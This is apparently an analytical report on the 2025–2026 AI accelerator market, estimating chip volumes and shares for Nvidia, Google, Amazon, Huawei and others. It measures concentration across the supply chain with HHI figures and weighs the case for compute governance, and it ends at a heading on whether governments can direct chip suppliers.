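The sites probably hold 70% to 85% of Anthropic's chips, since SemiAnalysis reports that some of Anthropic's capacity predates the sites. As a rough guess, Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips is 60% to 90%. Epoch AI's currently published version of this model gives 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million.

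Amazon's 1.4 million is near the bottom of that interval. It fits the site estimates only if the two sites held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips, which would put both shares close to the top of their ranges. Either Anthropic uses nearly all of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, or the sites hold fewer than the satellite images suggest. A year earlier, in February 2025, Morgan Stanley had come much closer by using TSMC's packaging capacity to forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Epoch AI now assigns the same number to 2025 and about 300,000 more to 2024.

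If Amazon's chip count had been 2.5 million, and 80% of those chips had arrived in 2025, Amazon would have supplied 9% of the year's computing power from the five largest designers. The corrected count of 1.4 million lowers Amazon's share to 5% and raises Nvidia's from 62% to 65%, although the estimate of Nvidia's own computing power is unchanged.

Amazon executives said "over 1.4 million" chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or running. The statement also appears to describe early February rather than the end of December. For these reasons, Epoch AI suggests an error of about 10%. The figure also leaves out Trainium3, which became generally available only in December 2025, so it may understate Amazon's total somewhat.

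Estimates of how many Trainium1 and Inferentia chips Amazon added in 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million. This uncertainty has a limited effect on estimates of Amazon's total computing power, because each of these older chips has only about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power. Even a million of them would make up around a fifth of the total.

### Huawei and Cambricon

Huawei's main AI chips are the Ascend 910B and the newer, more powerful 910C. Analysts disagree about how many of each it produced in 2025:

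| Source of the estimate | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Bloomberg | Not given | About 300,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 Ascends in total | |
| Epoch AI's choice | About 200,000 | About 600,000 |

Epoch AI trusts SemiAnalysis most because its work on Huawei is far more detailed, while the other analysts' figures come only from media reports. Epoch thinks the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Huawei also used imported memory and silicon from TSMC until export controls tightened, which would explain the department's lower figure. But the department also had a reason to play down Huawei's output, since a low figure makes the controls look effective.

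Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 total at 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval seems too narrow, because two other estimates fall below it. Bernstein's even split between the two models would give about 390,000 H100e, and the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips would give about 150,000 even if all of them were 910Cs. Huawei's share of the five designers' computing power for the year is therefore 4% on Epoch AI's estimate but only about 1% on the Commerce Department's.

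Cambricon has the smallest volume of these vendors and the best-documented count. According to its annual report, it sold 117,436 units across all products in 2025. Some were small chips for devices outside data centers, which brought in 3.39 million yuan. At the 2024 average price of about 471 yuan, that is roughly 7,200 chips, which leaves about 110,000 units of the Siyuan 590, its data-center accelerator. Epoch AI bases its 2024 estimate on production instead. Cambricon made 127,673 units in 2025, up about 410%, which implies about 25,000 in 2024. If those are counted as Siyuan 590 sales, sales of the chip more than quadrupled in 2025.

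The Siyuan 590's performance is much less clear than the number Cambricon sold. Epoch AI uses a press figure of 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about a quarter of an H100's. By that figure, the year's sales come to roughly 29,000 H100e, which would barely change any vendor's share of the world market. Cambricon is growing quickly, though. Bloomberg reported that it aimed for 500,000 chips in 2026, and that Huawei planned to double its output of the 910C.

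### Smaller programs and start-ups

Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 accelerators in 2025, worth about $3 billion. Each is roughly equal to an H100 by its specifications, so meeting that goal would have made Intel's volume about a third of AMD's, measured in H100 equivalents. Intel had missed a $500 million target in 2024, and in mid-2025 it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory. Epoch AI doubts that Intel met its 2025 goal.

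Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. Most were probably the older MTIA 100 and 200, which each have a small fraction of an H100's computing power, so they probably provide less computing power in total than AMD's chips, even if the number of chips is similar. Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips, but there is little public information about how many. In its data on chip ownership, Epoch AI describes both companies' output as far below Google's and Amazon's.

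The start-ups' chips are mostly specialized for fast inference. Groq told investors to expect $500 million in revenue for 2025. Cerebras has a large contract with OpenAI, but neither Cerebras nor SambaNova has published much about its shipments. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks how often research papers mention each chip, and projects 264 mentions of Groq and 242 of Cerebras in 2026, against 44,715 of Nvidia. Mentions are a poor guide to sales. TPU mentions fell 7% even as Google bought more TPUs, and papers on a start-up's chips often have authors from that start-up.

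Nvidia took over Groq in December 2025. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expands Product Portfolio to Address AI Training and Inference* (2026) describes the first resulting product, the Groq 3 LPU, an inference chip that Samsung manufactures and Nvidia expected to ship in the second half of 2026. Nvidia's data-center business is therefore no longer limited to GPUs, so if GPUs lose market share, Nvidia may not lose as much.

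### Broadcom and Marvell in the rankings

Rankings of AI chip companies can count the same TPUs under either Broadcom or Google. Rankings by revenue count them under Broadcom, which sells them, while rankings by designer usually count them under Google, which sets the architecture. This is why some rankings put Broadcom second to Nvidia and omit Google, while others list Google and omit Broadcom, and both can be right. Adding the two companies' figures together would count nearly all of Broadcom's accelerators twice.

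About $7 billion of Broadcom's $20 billion for 2025 came from networking, so only the remaining $13 billion should be compared with AMD's roughly $7 billion from Instinct GPUs. Broadcom's accelerator business is still almost twice the size of AMD's.

Marvell and Alchip, which help Amazon with Trainium, earn far less from it than Broadcom earns from the TPU. Amazon bargains hard with its suppliers, according to SemiAnalysis. Trainium2 added about as much computing power in 2025 as all of AMD's GPUs, but at $4,000 per chip, Amazon spent only about $4.4 billion on the Trainium2 chips. Much of that would have gone to TSMC and the memory makers, so a ranking of design firms by revenue shows very little of Amazon's program.

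Asianet Newsable's *AVGO Stock Dips 4% After-Hours* (2026) names Marvell and the Taiwanese designer MediaTek as Broadcom's rivals and reports that both are expanding their partnerships with cloud companies. A cloud company that wants its own accelerator therefore has some choice of design partner, even if Broadcom is by far the largest.

### TrendForce's forecasts for 2026

In October 2025, TrendForce predicted that ASIC shipments would pass GPU shipments in 2026. In January, TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026) put GPUs at 69.7% of the year's shipments and ASICs at 27.8%. The two forecasts use different units, so they may not conflict. The October forecast follows an estimate of Nvidia's share of the AI chip market and appears to count chips, while the January one counts AI servers, which each hold several chips.

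Both forecasts could come true. GPU servers would outnumber ASIC servers by about 2.5 to 1, so ASICs would outnumber GPUs only if the average ASIC server held more than about 2.5 times as many chips as the average GPU server. If every GPU server held eight GPUs, as a standard Nvidia H100 server does, the average ASIC server would need more than about 20 chips. The threshold is lower if many GPU servers hold fewer than eight. It also depends on whether TrendForce counts a rack such as the NVL72 as one server or many.

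By Epoch AI's count, Google and Amazon together took delivery of 1.11 million custom chips in the third quarter of 2025, while Nvidia and AMD sold 1.15 million GPUs. If Huawei's 200,000 Ascends are counted as ASICs, custom chips outnumbered GPUs a year earlier than TrendForce forecast in October. But the GPUs had more than twice the computing power of the Google, Amazon and Huawei chips combined.

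GPUs kept their lead in servers. In April 2026, TrendForce slightly lowered its forecast for ASICs because delays to Meta's in-house chip had increased demand for GPUs, and it kept its forecast for the GPU share above 70% (*Server Market Bulletin*, 2026). It expected more than two million AI servers for the year. GPU servers accounted for more than half of all server spending in the second quarter, $87.4 billion out of $166.3 billion, according to the research firm IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026).

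TrendForce expects the ASIC share of AI servers to rise to nearly 40% by 2030. That would be a gradual shift, and GPUs would still be more common.

### Sales in 2026

The move toward custom chips looks faster when measured by revenue. Broadcom (2026) reported $16.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue for the quarter ending 2 August, up 221% from a year earlier. It expected $21.7 billion for the quarter ending 1 November, up 236% from a year earlier.

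That quarter covers almost the same period as Nvidia's, which ended on 25 October, and both companies' figures include networking. A year earlier, Broadcom had earned about $6.5 billion and Nvidia's data-center business $51.2 billion, so Broadcom had 11% of their combined revenue. Broadcom's forecast of $21.7 billion, compared with Nvidia's reported $107.6 billion, would raise that share to 17%. The share would still rise unless Broadcom missed its forecast by a wide margin. The shift in computing power is probably larger, because custom chips cost much less per H100e, at least at 2025 prices.

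Nvidia's quarterly revenue still grew by far more over the year, about $56 billion compared with Broadcom's $15 billion. Broadcom is gaining share even though Nvidia's revenue has more than doubled.

#### AMD's slower start

AMD shows no such gain yet. Its data-center revenue rose 97% to $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*), while Nvidia's grew 110%.

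AMD's GPU revenue may have grown more slowly than its CPU revenue. According to Kovar, chief executive Lisa Su said that server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled. If CPU revenue more than doubled while the whole segment grew by 97%, revenue from Instinct GPUs must have grown by less. Starting from Epoch AI's range for the third quarter of 2025, Instinct revenue would now be at most $3.2 billion to $4.6 billion, and even the upper end is only around 4% of Nvidia's data-center revenue.

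AMD's new MI455X only began shipping in volume during that quarter, so the results include little revenue from it. Epoch AI had attributed most earlier Instinct sales to Meta and Microsoft. The first customers for the new chip also include Anthropic, OpenAI and Oracle. AMD and its customers plan deployments that will draw roughly 3 gigawatts in 2027. Su told investors that AI revenue would grow faster that year than AMD had projected three months earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Surges After Hours As Q3 Sales Surge 45%* (2026).

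#### TPUs for outside buyers

Google now sells TPUs as well as renting them out. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, reports that sales of TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue reached $30.7 billion. Google didn't give a figure for TPU system sales. Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian described a TPU system as a package of hardware and software, with a good deal of value beyond the chip.

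These sales complicate the market-share figures. The estimates for 2025 value a TPU at what Google pays Broadcom. When an outside customer buys one as part of a system, the price also includes Google's markup, software and networking, so Google's share in dollars can rise even if the amount of computing power supplied stays the same. The same TPU may also appear in both companies' revenue, as a chip in Broadcom's and as part of a system in Google's.

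Anthropic is the most important outside buyer. Broadcom expects Anthropic to become its largest XPU customer in 2027, ahead of Google, according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028* (2026). Anthropic plans to deploy 5 gigawatts of a new TPU that year and another 10 gigawatts in 2028. OpenAI is designing its own accelerator with Broadcom's help and could deploy more than 5 gigawatts of the next version, called Jalapeno, in 2028.

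OpenAI has already contracted for more computing capacity from Nvidia's rivals than from Nvidia. In mid-2026, Air Street Press counted 26 gigawatts in OpenAI's signed and disclosed deals: 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems (38%), 10 of custom chips from Broadcom and 6 of AMD GPUs. Only 1 of Anthropic's 6 gigawatts was from Nvidia, and that total omits some of its TPU and Trainium capacity because the companies haven't disclosed all of it in gigawatts.

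Broadcom assumes in its forecasts that most of this will be built. It expects AI revenue to rise from about $58 billion in fiscal 2026 to $115 billion in 2027 and $230 billion in 2028, and the 2028 figure is more than Nvidia's entire revenue for the year that ended in January 2026. Tan said that Broadcom had secured the supplies to meet these forecasts, but he was less sure that the data centers would be ready. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) quotes him as saying that Broadcom could ship significantly more chips, but that it had to ask whether customers would deploy them on time.

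Much of the growth also depends on two customers that must raise a lot of money. Financial Express' *UBS stays bullish on Broadcom’s AI story* (2026) puts Broadcom's agreements with leading AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, at more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. Broadcom is helping to arrange the financing in partnership with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. If Anthropic or OpenAI runs short of capital, custom chips could lose much of their expected gain, and Broadcom would be exposed both as the supplier and as a sponsor of the financing.

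## How concentrated the market is, and at which layers

The growth of custom chips reduces concentration among chip designers but not among manufacturers, since TSMC makes both TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Concentration therefore has to be measured separately at each layer of the supply chain.

### Concentration among chip designers

Antitrust agencies usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market:

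HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of five equal firms scores 5 × 20² = 2,000. Because market shares are squared, one firm with 60% of a market adds 3,600 points, while six firms with 10% each add 600 in total.

The table below applies the formula to the computing power Voronoi reports for the fourth quarter of 2025, first for all five vendors and then for Nvidia and AMD alone.

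| Vendor | Share of five vendors | Squared | Share of Nvidia and AMD | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 65.6% | 4,298 | 92.9% | 8,632 |
| Google | 21.6% | 467 | | |
| AMD | 5.0% | 25 | 7.1% | 50 |
| Amazon | 4.9% | 24 | | |
| Huawei | 2.9% | 9 | | |
| HHI | | about 4,820 | | about 8,680 |

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The five-vendor market is about as concentrated as a market with two equal-sized firms, and the market for Nvidia and AMD GPUs is close to a monopoly. Nvidia accounts for 89% of the five-vendor score, so the score would change little if the other four vendors divided the rest of the market differently.

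The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines it issued with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), treats any market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated. That threshold still applies. Conversable Economist's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines Will Remain* (2025) quotes a memorandum in which Andrew Ferguson, then the FTC's new head, said the guidelines were in effect. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal guide updated in July 2026, describes them as still shaping the agencies' reviews. Both scores also exceed the 2010 guidelines' more lenient threshold of 2,500 (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

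The market is above the 1,800 threshold whether share is measured by chips, computing power or spending. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's estimates give an HHI of about 3,050 by number of chips, 4,600 by computing power and 6,300 by purchase cost. If designers outside the five supplied 10% of the fourth quarter's computing power, the index would still be about 3,900. Nvidia's share would have to fall below roughly 42% before the index could drop to 1,800, because a 42.4% share alone adds about 1,800 points.

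The agencies use the index to screen mergers, and a high score is not itself illegal. They presume that a merger harms competition if the index would rise by more than 100 points and end above 1,800, though the companies can rebut that presumption. A merger of firms with percentage shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, so a merger of Nvidia and AMD would add 2 × 65.6 × 5.0 = 656 points.

Nvidia's takeover of Groq probably added far less. Groq's expected 2025 revenue was about 0.25% of a market worth roughly $200 billion. With Nvidia at 81% of that market, the increase would be 2 × 81 × 0.25, or about 40 points. A dominant firm can therefore buy a young rival without triggering the presumption, even one that might have become a serious competitor.

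### Share, market power, chokepoints and jurisdiction

Market power is the ability to charge well above the competitive price without losing most of one's customers. A high share of sales or of the stock is often a sign of market power, but is not the same thing. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines With Significant Changes*, a footnote in the guidelines says the DOJ and FTC infer that a firm has, or is approaching, monopoly power once its share reaches 50%. Nvidia's share is above 50% when measured by computing power or dollars, but was 42% by number of chips.

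Prices are more direct evidence of market power. Nvidia earns nearly six times the production cost of a B200, which suggests that it has substantial market power, though some of that markup may last only as long as chips are scarce. Jackson and Hogg also caution that high profits in these markets may, at least initially, be a reward for investment and innovation.

A chokepoint is a stage of supply that one or a few actors control and that buyers cannot avoid. Nvidia has a high market share but is not a complete chokepoint, since a developer that cannot get its GPUs may be able to rent TPUs or Trainium chips. A much smaller and less well-known firm can be a chokepoint if every product needs its part. ASML, which makes lithography machines, bought its light-source supplier and took a 24.9% stake in the Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optical parts.

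Jurisdiction concerns which government can give binding orders to the firms at a given stage. Many competing firms at a stage may all be in one country, while a monopolist may be beyond the reach of the government that wants to regulate it.

A hypothetical example shows how market share, concentration, market power and chokepoints differ. Suppose ten companies design accelerators, each with 10% of the market, and one foundry makes all their chips. The HHI is 10 × 10² = 1,000 for designers and 10,000 for foundries. No designer has a high share. Nor does any have much market power, provided that customers can switch cheaply, because a customer who dislikes one price has nine alternatives. The foundry has 100% of its market and could probably raise prices until it had taken most of the designers' profit. It is also a chokepoint, because all ten designers would run out of new chips if it stopped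 work.

Suppose the foundry is in one country and the designers are in ten others. Only the foundry's government could halt all production with a single order. If ten equal foundries in the same country replaced it, the HHI for foundries would fall to 1,000 and no company would be a chokepoint, but the government could still halt all production. The HHI doesn't reflect this dependence because it measures only how companies divide a market.

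The real industry has one dominant designer instead of ten equal ones, but its manufacturing is very close to the first version of the thought experiment.

### From lithography machines to data centers

The shares in lithography, manufacturing and memory come from Jackson and Hogg and are mostly from 2024 and 2025. The HHI figures are rough calculations from the shares.

| Layer | Leading firms | Share | Approximate HHI | Home |
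|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography for the most advanced chips | ASML | All | 10,000 | Netherlands |
| Manufacture of AI accelerators | TSMC | 97–99% | Over 9,400 | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix over 50% | At least 3,750 | South Korea, US |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google | 66% and 22% | 4,820 | US |
| Ownership of computing power | Five hyperscalers | 71%, of which Google about 25% | 1,150–1,400 | US |

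#### Lithography

Lithography machines project the pattern of a chip's circuits onto silicon. The latest generations of chips have features so small that manufacturers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print them. ASML is the only company that has commercialized EUV machines. Its two main rivals in lithography, Nikon and Canon, have not managed to do so.

This is the most concentrated layer, because ASML is the only supplier of leading-edge machines and they have no substitute. A manufacturer can do without these machines only by accepting older technology, as Chinese foundries do for Huawei's chips. If ASML stopped delivering machines, the effect would be delayed because TSMC could go on making chips with the ones it already has. An interruption at TSMC itself would nearly end the supply of new accelerators once the chips already in production had shipped.

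#### Manufacturing and packaging

TSMC has over 60% of contract chip manufacturing and about 90% of the market for the most advanced chips. Its management said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators use its technology, and Voronoi's figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 support this claim. If TSMC made every chip in those figures except Huawei's, it made 97% of the computing power, which gives an HHI of about 9,430. Huawei's output also included some silicon from TSMC, so TSMC's share may be slightly higher.

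Samsung and Intel are the potential alternatives to TSMC. Samsung has built up advanced capacity by seeking orders for custom chips, and it makes the inference chip that Nvidia developed from Groq's technology. Intel has reportedly started large-scale production of its most advanced chips in the United States after a $32 billion investment. Neither had taken a noticeable share of accelerator manufacturing from TSMC by the end of 2025.

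Specialist firms such as ASE and Amkor have long packaged chips that others manufacture, but TSMC, Samsung and Intel now do more of this work themselves for advanced chips, including AI accelerators. Jackson and Hogg found little public information on market shares in packaging. TSMC both manufactures and packages Nvidia's chips, so a designer in Nvidia's position that wanted to leave TSMC would have to find a new way to package its chips as well as a new foundry.

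#### Memory

Three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. If they supply the whole market and SK Hynix has at least half, the HHI is at least 50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750. Buyers can make the three suppliers compete for orders, though perhaps less easily than with ordinary memory chips, which follow industry standards, so one maker's product can replace another's. High-bandwidth memory has been changing faster than the standards, and Nvidia has used custom versions.

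Memory also made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Digital Today reports. Logic, the silicon that does the calculations, made up only about 13%. A stage can therefore be a near-monopoly and still account for a small share of the cost, so spending is a poor guide to where the chokepoints are.

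On the available figures, design software is less concentrated. Three firms, including Cadence and Synopsys, have more than 60% of the market, which implies an HHI of at least 1,200, though the real value may be well above that.

#### Ownership

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of the world's AI computing power to the five American hyperscalers, counting Oracle. Google has the most, with about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. The five companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

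Ownership is only moderately concentrated by HHI, although the five largest owners hold about 71% between them. Google's quarter contributes 625 points. The other four hold about 46%, which adds 529 points if they are equal in size, for a total of 1,154. Unequal sizes and smaller owners would raise the total, probably to no more than 1,400. Ownership is the only layer in the table below the 1,800 threshold. The US government alone has very wide reach over this layer, because all five of the largest owners are American.

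These shares are less certain than the estimates of total sales. Nvidia has disclosed only that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half between companies using analysts' estimates, many of them from 2024, and checks the results against capital spending. For 2025 it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle. Knowing who owns the chips also reveals little about who uses them, even within one company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes that Google and Meta do not assign all their chips to their own AI laboratories.

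Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any of the leading American hyperscalers and a smaller share than in earlier years. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that over 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 despite export controls. Even if all of them were H100s, they would add only about half a percentage point to China's share of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, but they would add about 10% to China's own stock of roughly a million. Smuggling continued in 2025. Chips rented abroad could add more, but Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much.

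#### Whose jurisdiction

No country has every layer of the supply chain within its borders. The US government has direct authority over most chip designers and owners, but ASML is subject to Dutch law and TSMC to Taiwanese law. US rules can still apply to foreign suppliers. Tighter export controls, for example, cut Huawei off from TSMC's chips. Unlike domestic regulation, such controls depend partly on cooperation from other governments.

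Nvidia's lead is smaller in China, where IDC puts its share of AI chips at 55%, with 2.2 million cards, and Huawei's at nearly 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Nvidia claimed 95% before the sanctions. Epoch AI finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power. Both findings can be true because IDC counts cards, and Nvidia's H20 has only about a fifth of the computing power of Huawei's Ascend 910C. China's market is still highly concentrated, with an HHI of around 3,500, but its two largest suppliers are subject to rival governments.

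### Why Nvidia's position lasts

#### CUDA and the cost of switching

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. Developers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch. The framework passes each operation to a library of routines tuned for a particular chip, and a compiler and driver turn those routines into instructions the chip can run. On Nvidia's hardware, the libraries, compiler and driver are built around CUDA.

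A developer who moves to another chip needs replacement software at every level. Replacements generally exist for common operations. Routines that a team has written for its own models are harder to replace, because engineers must rewrite and tune them, then check that the model still trains properly and runs fast enough. Open-source projects have tried to reproduce CUDA's advantages, but Jackson and Hogg say CUDA has in essence become the industry standard. They also cite a 2024 European Commission merger review that counted the need for a well-developed software stack among the barriers to entry in data-center GPUs.

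Research papers give some idea of how strong the habit of using Nvidia chips is. Air Street Press projects that Nvidia's chips will account for about 91% of chip mentions in papers in 2026, and AMD's for about 1%. The RTX 4090, an Nvidia gaming card, has nearly 14 times as many mentions as all of AMD's chips combined. A student can learn CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, on a gaming card and later use it in a data center, so Nvidia gains future customers long before they control a budget. Papers are poor evidence of what the largest developers use, because those developers publish less of their best work.

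The cost of switching weighs most heavily on small buyers, because much of it is fixed. Switching pays off roughly when:

spending on chips × fraction saved > cost of moving the software

As a hypothetical example, if moving the software cost $50 million and the alternative saved 30%, the buyer would break even after spending about $170 million. A hyperscaler that spends $17 billion a year on accelerators would reach that point in less than a week, while a university never would. In practice, some of the cost recurs with every new model or chip, but larger buyers still have an advantage.

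#### Networks, capacity and guarantees

Training a large model requires thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so the network between them affects how much of their computing power a developer can use. Nvidia expanded into this business by buying the networking company Mellanox. Nvidia's networking revenue was about $31 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, more than four times AMD's estimated revenue from data-center GPUs in 2025. In an NVL72 rack, Nvidia's links and switches connect the 72 GPUs, and the customer buys the chips and network together. A customer who later chooses AMD would normally need a separate cluster with a different network.

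Scarcity also helps Nvidia. Demand for AI infrastructure has often exceeded supply, and new chip factories take years to build, so chip designers must reserve packaging and high-bandwidth memory well in advance. Whatever Nvidia reserves is unavailable to its rivals until suppliers expand. Suppliers deciding whether to add a production line presumably find Nvidia an attractive customer because its orders are large and fairly predictable. Epoch AI cites an industry analyst's claim that limited supplies of TPUs forced Google to buy large quantities of Nvidia GPUs, though one analyst's claim is weak evidence. Some rivals can still get supplies. Broadcom's chief executive says the company has secured what it needs to meet its forecasts through 2028.

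Nvidia also supports some of its customers financially. It has invested in CoreWeave and agreed, through 2032, to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. The guarantee makes it less risky for CoreWeave to expand with Nvidia's chips. A rival trying to win such a customer might have to offer similar protection as well as a cheaper chip.

### Buyers large enough to leave

Google shows that a big enough buyer can do most of its computing without Nvidia. TPUs provide almost 4 million (confidence interval 3.1 million to 4.5 million) of its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, which is about three-quarters of its computing power or slightly more.

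The savings explain why Google designs its own chips. The computing power Google bought for about $12 billion in 2025 would have cost $42 billion at the B200's price per H100e. The difference of about $30 billion overstates the saving, because it leaves out Google's spending on chip design and software, and because Nvidia would surely have offered a discount on an order of that size. But even half that amount would pay for a great deal of engineering.

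Google remains a major Nvidia customer despite having its own chips, called TPUs. If it accounted for 9% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, it paid Nvidia about $17 billion in 2025, more than it spent on TPUs. Epoch AI considers a share of 5% or less unlikely, and even 5% would be nearly $10 billion. Google rents computing power to other companies, and Nvidia's chips are still the most popular choice among those customers. Even if a cloud company moves its own models to its own chips, its customers have to move their software themselves.

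Nvidia's chips provide most of the AI computing power that each of the other four hyperscalers has acquired, including Amazon, despite its large Trainium program. OpenAI's large contracts with Nvidia's rivals have not yet produced working data centers. Just under 5% of the GPUs in the Nvidia Grace-Blackwell systems that Air Street Press tracks were in operation by July 2026, and Broadcom's custom chip for OpenAI had not yet shipped in volume.

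A smaller developer can avoid much of the cost of designing a chip by renting TPUs or Trainium chips. It still has to adapt its software, and it becomes dependent on a cloud provider that also designed the chip. If it later has a dispute with that provider, it cannot run the same software on the same kind of chip at many other clouds, as a user of Nvidia GPUs can.

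## The argument that few suppliers make AI easier to govern

Anyone who wants a large cluster of AI chips usually has to go through a few companies, and Sastry and colleagues base much of their case for compute governance on that fact. They rate compute and the other inputs to AI development (data, algorithms and skilled people) on four properties. They rate compute high on all four and none of the other inputs high on any.

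The first property, detectability, comes from the size of AI clusters. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and in 2023 only about 140 data centers had a capacity above 100 megawatts. Chips are also excludable, because a chip busy with one user's work can't do another's, and its owner can disconnect anyone. Published algorithms are much harder to withhold, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict RSA encryption. Compute is quantifiable because anyone with access can count chips and look up their specifications. The last property is the concentrated supply chain, which Sastry and colleagues call a key factor in strengthening the other three.

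They don't set out the argument about suppliers as a list of premises, but it needs these four:

1. Frontier AI needs a very large amount of compute.
2. A few companies supply that compute.
3. A government can direct those companies.
4. Directing them changes what AI developers do.

### How much compute frontier AI needs

Algorithms keep improving, so a given capability takes less compute each year. At the rental price and chip utilization that Sastry and colleagues assumed in 2024, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $520 million. If, for illustration, the compute needed for the same result halved every year, after five years the run would take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and cost $16 million, even if chips became no cheaper. Many more organizations could afford that, and a government watching only the largest buyers would miss most of them.

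Sastry and colleagues reply that a fixed level of capability gets cheaper while the frontier gets more expensive. The companies with the most chips benefit from better algorithms too. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that larger data centers and more efficient algorithms may already have given leading laboratories 100 times the effective compute of the first data centers that could serve GPT-4 to customers. Developers' spending also supports the premise that staying at the frontier takes a lot of compute. OpenAI is unlikely to have contracted for 26 gigawatts of capacity if it expected to need much less.

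The reply holds for risks that appear first in the most advanced models. But if models become dangerous at some fixed level of capability, controlling compute only delays when many people can train a model that capable.

Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. At 30% utilization, 128 H100s could do 10²³ operations in a month. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, tried to account for this by setting a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences, at 10²³ operations instead of the general 10²⁶. But a buyer of only 128 chips is easy to miss, even if few companies make them.

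#### The shift toward inference

Most existing rules count only training compute, a point *Beyond Training* (2026) makes about the thresholds in the EU AI Act, among others. Developers can now also improve a model's answers by using more compute when it runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers. A model trained with too little compute to meet a legal threshold might therefore perform as well as one that meets it.

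The effect has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that many current techniques reach a plateau, so giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it. According to *Beyond Training*, researchers increasingly think that training thresholds are still useful as a first screen but aren't enough on their own.

This is a problem for thresholds more than for the argument about suppliers. Inference at scale runs largely on the same vendors' chips, so a chip shortage limits a country's inference as well as its training. Small users do become harder to reach, because running a single copy of a trained model may take only a few dozen chips. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance works less well for small deployments, especially once a model's weights are public.

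### Few suppliers but many sites

The second premise is fairly well supported. Custom chips have reduced Nvidia's share of new computing power to about two-thirds, but five designers still supply perhaps 90% of the total, and TSMC makes nearly all of their chips. A government therefore needs cooperation from several designers instead of one, or from TSMC alone.

New ways of training pose a more serious challenge. Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips must exchange data constantly, but newer algorithms need much less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between distributed training, which uses several clusters, and decentralized training, which relies on hardware that a community contributes. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), start-ups have already trained models of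 up to 10 billion parameters across continents, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

Distributed training also allows "compute structuring," in which a developer splits a run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting threshold, much as a money launderer splits a large deposit into small ones. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, a run three times that size split evenly among four clouds would trigger no report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training continues to scale, governments could within a decade lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs.

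But spreading a training run over many sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. Someone still has to buy them, and the seller's records cover the sale wherever the chips are installed. This is presumably part of why Kryś and colleagues think export controls remain relevant. Records from a few suppliers become more useful if satellite images and electricity use become less informative.

Training on consumer hardware would be much harder to track. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes dividing training into tasks that consumer hardware can handle, so that networks of small actors could train capable models without a large data center. Nvidia dominates gaming cards too, but about 12 million PC graphics cards are sold each quarter, and a list of their buyers would be little help in identifying who is training AI.

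### Whether governments can direct the suppliers

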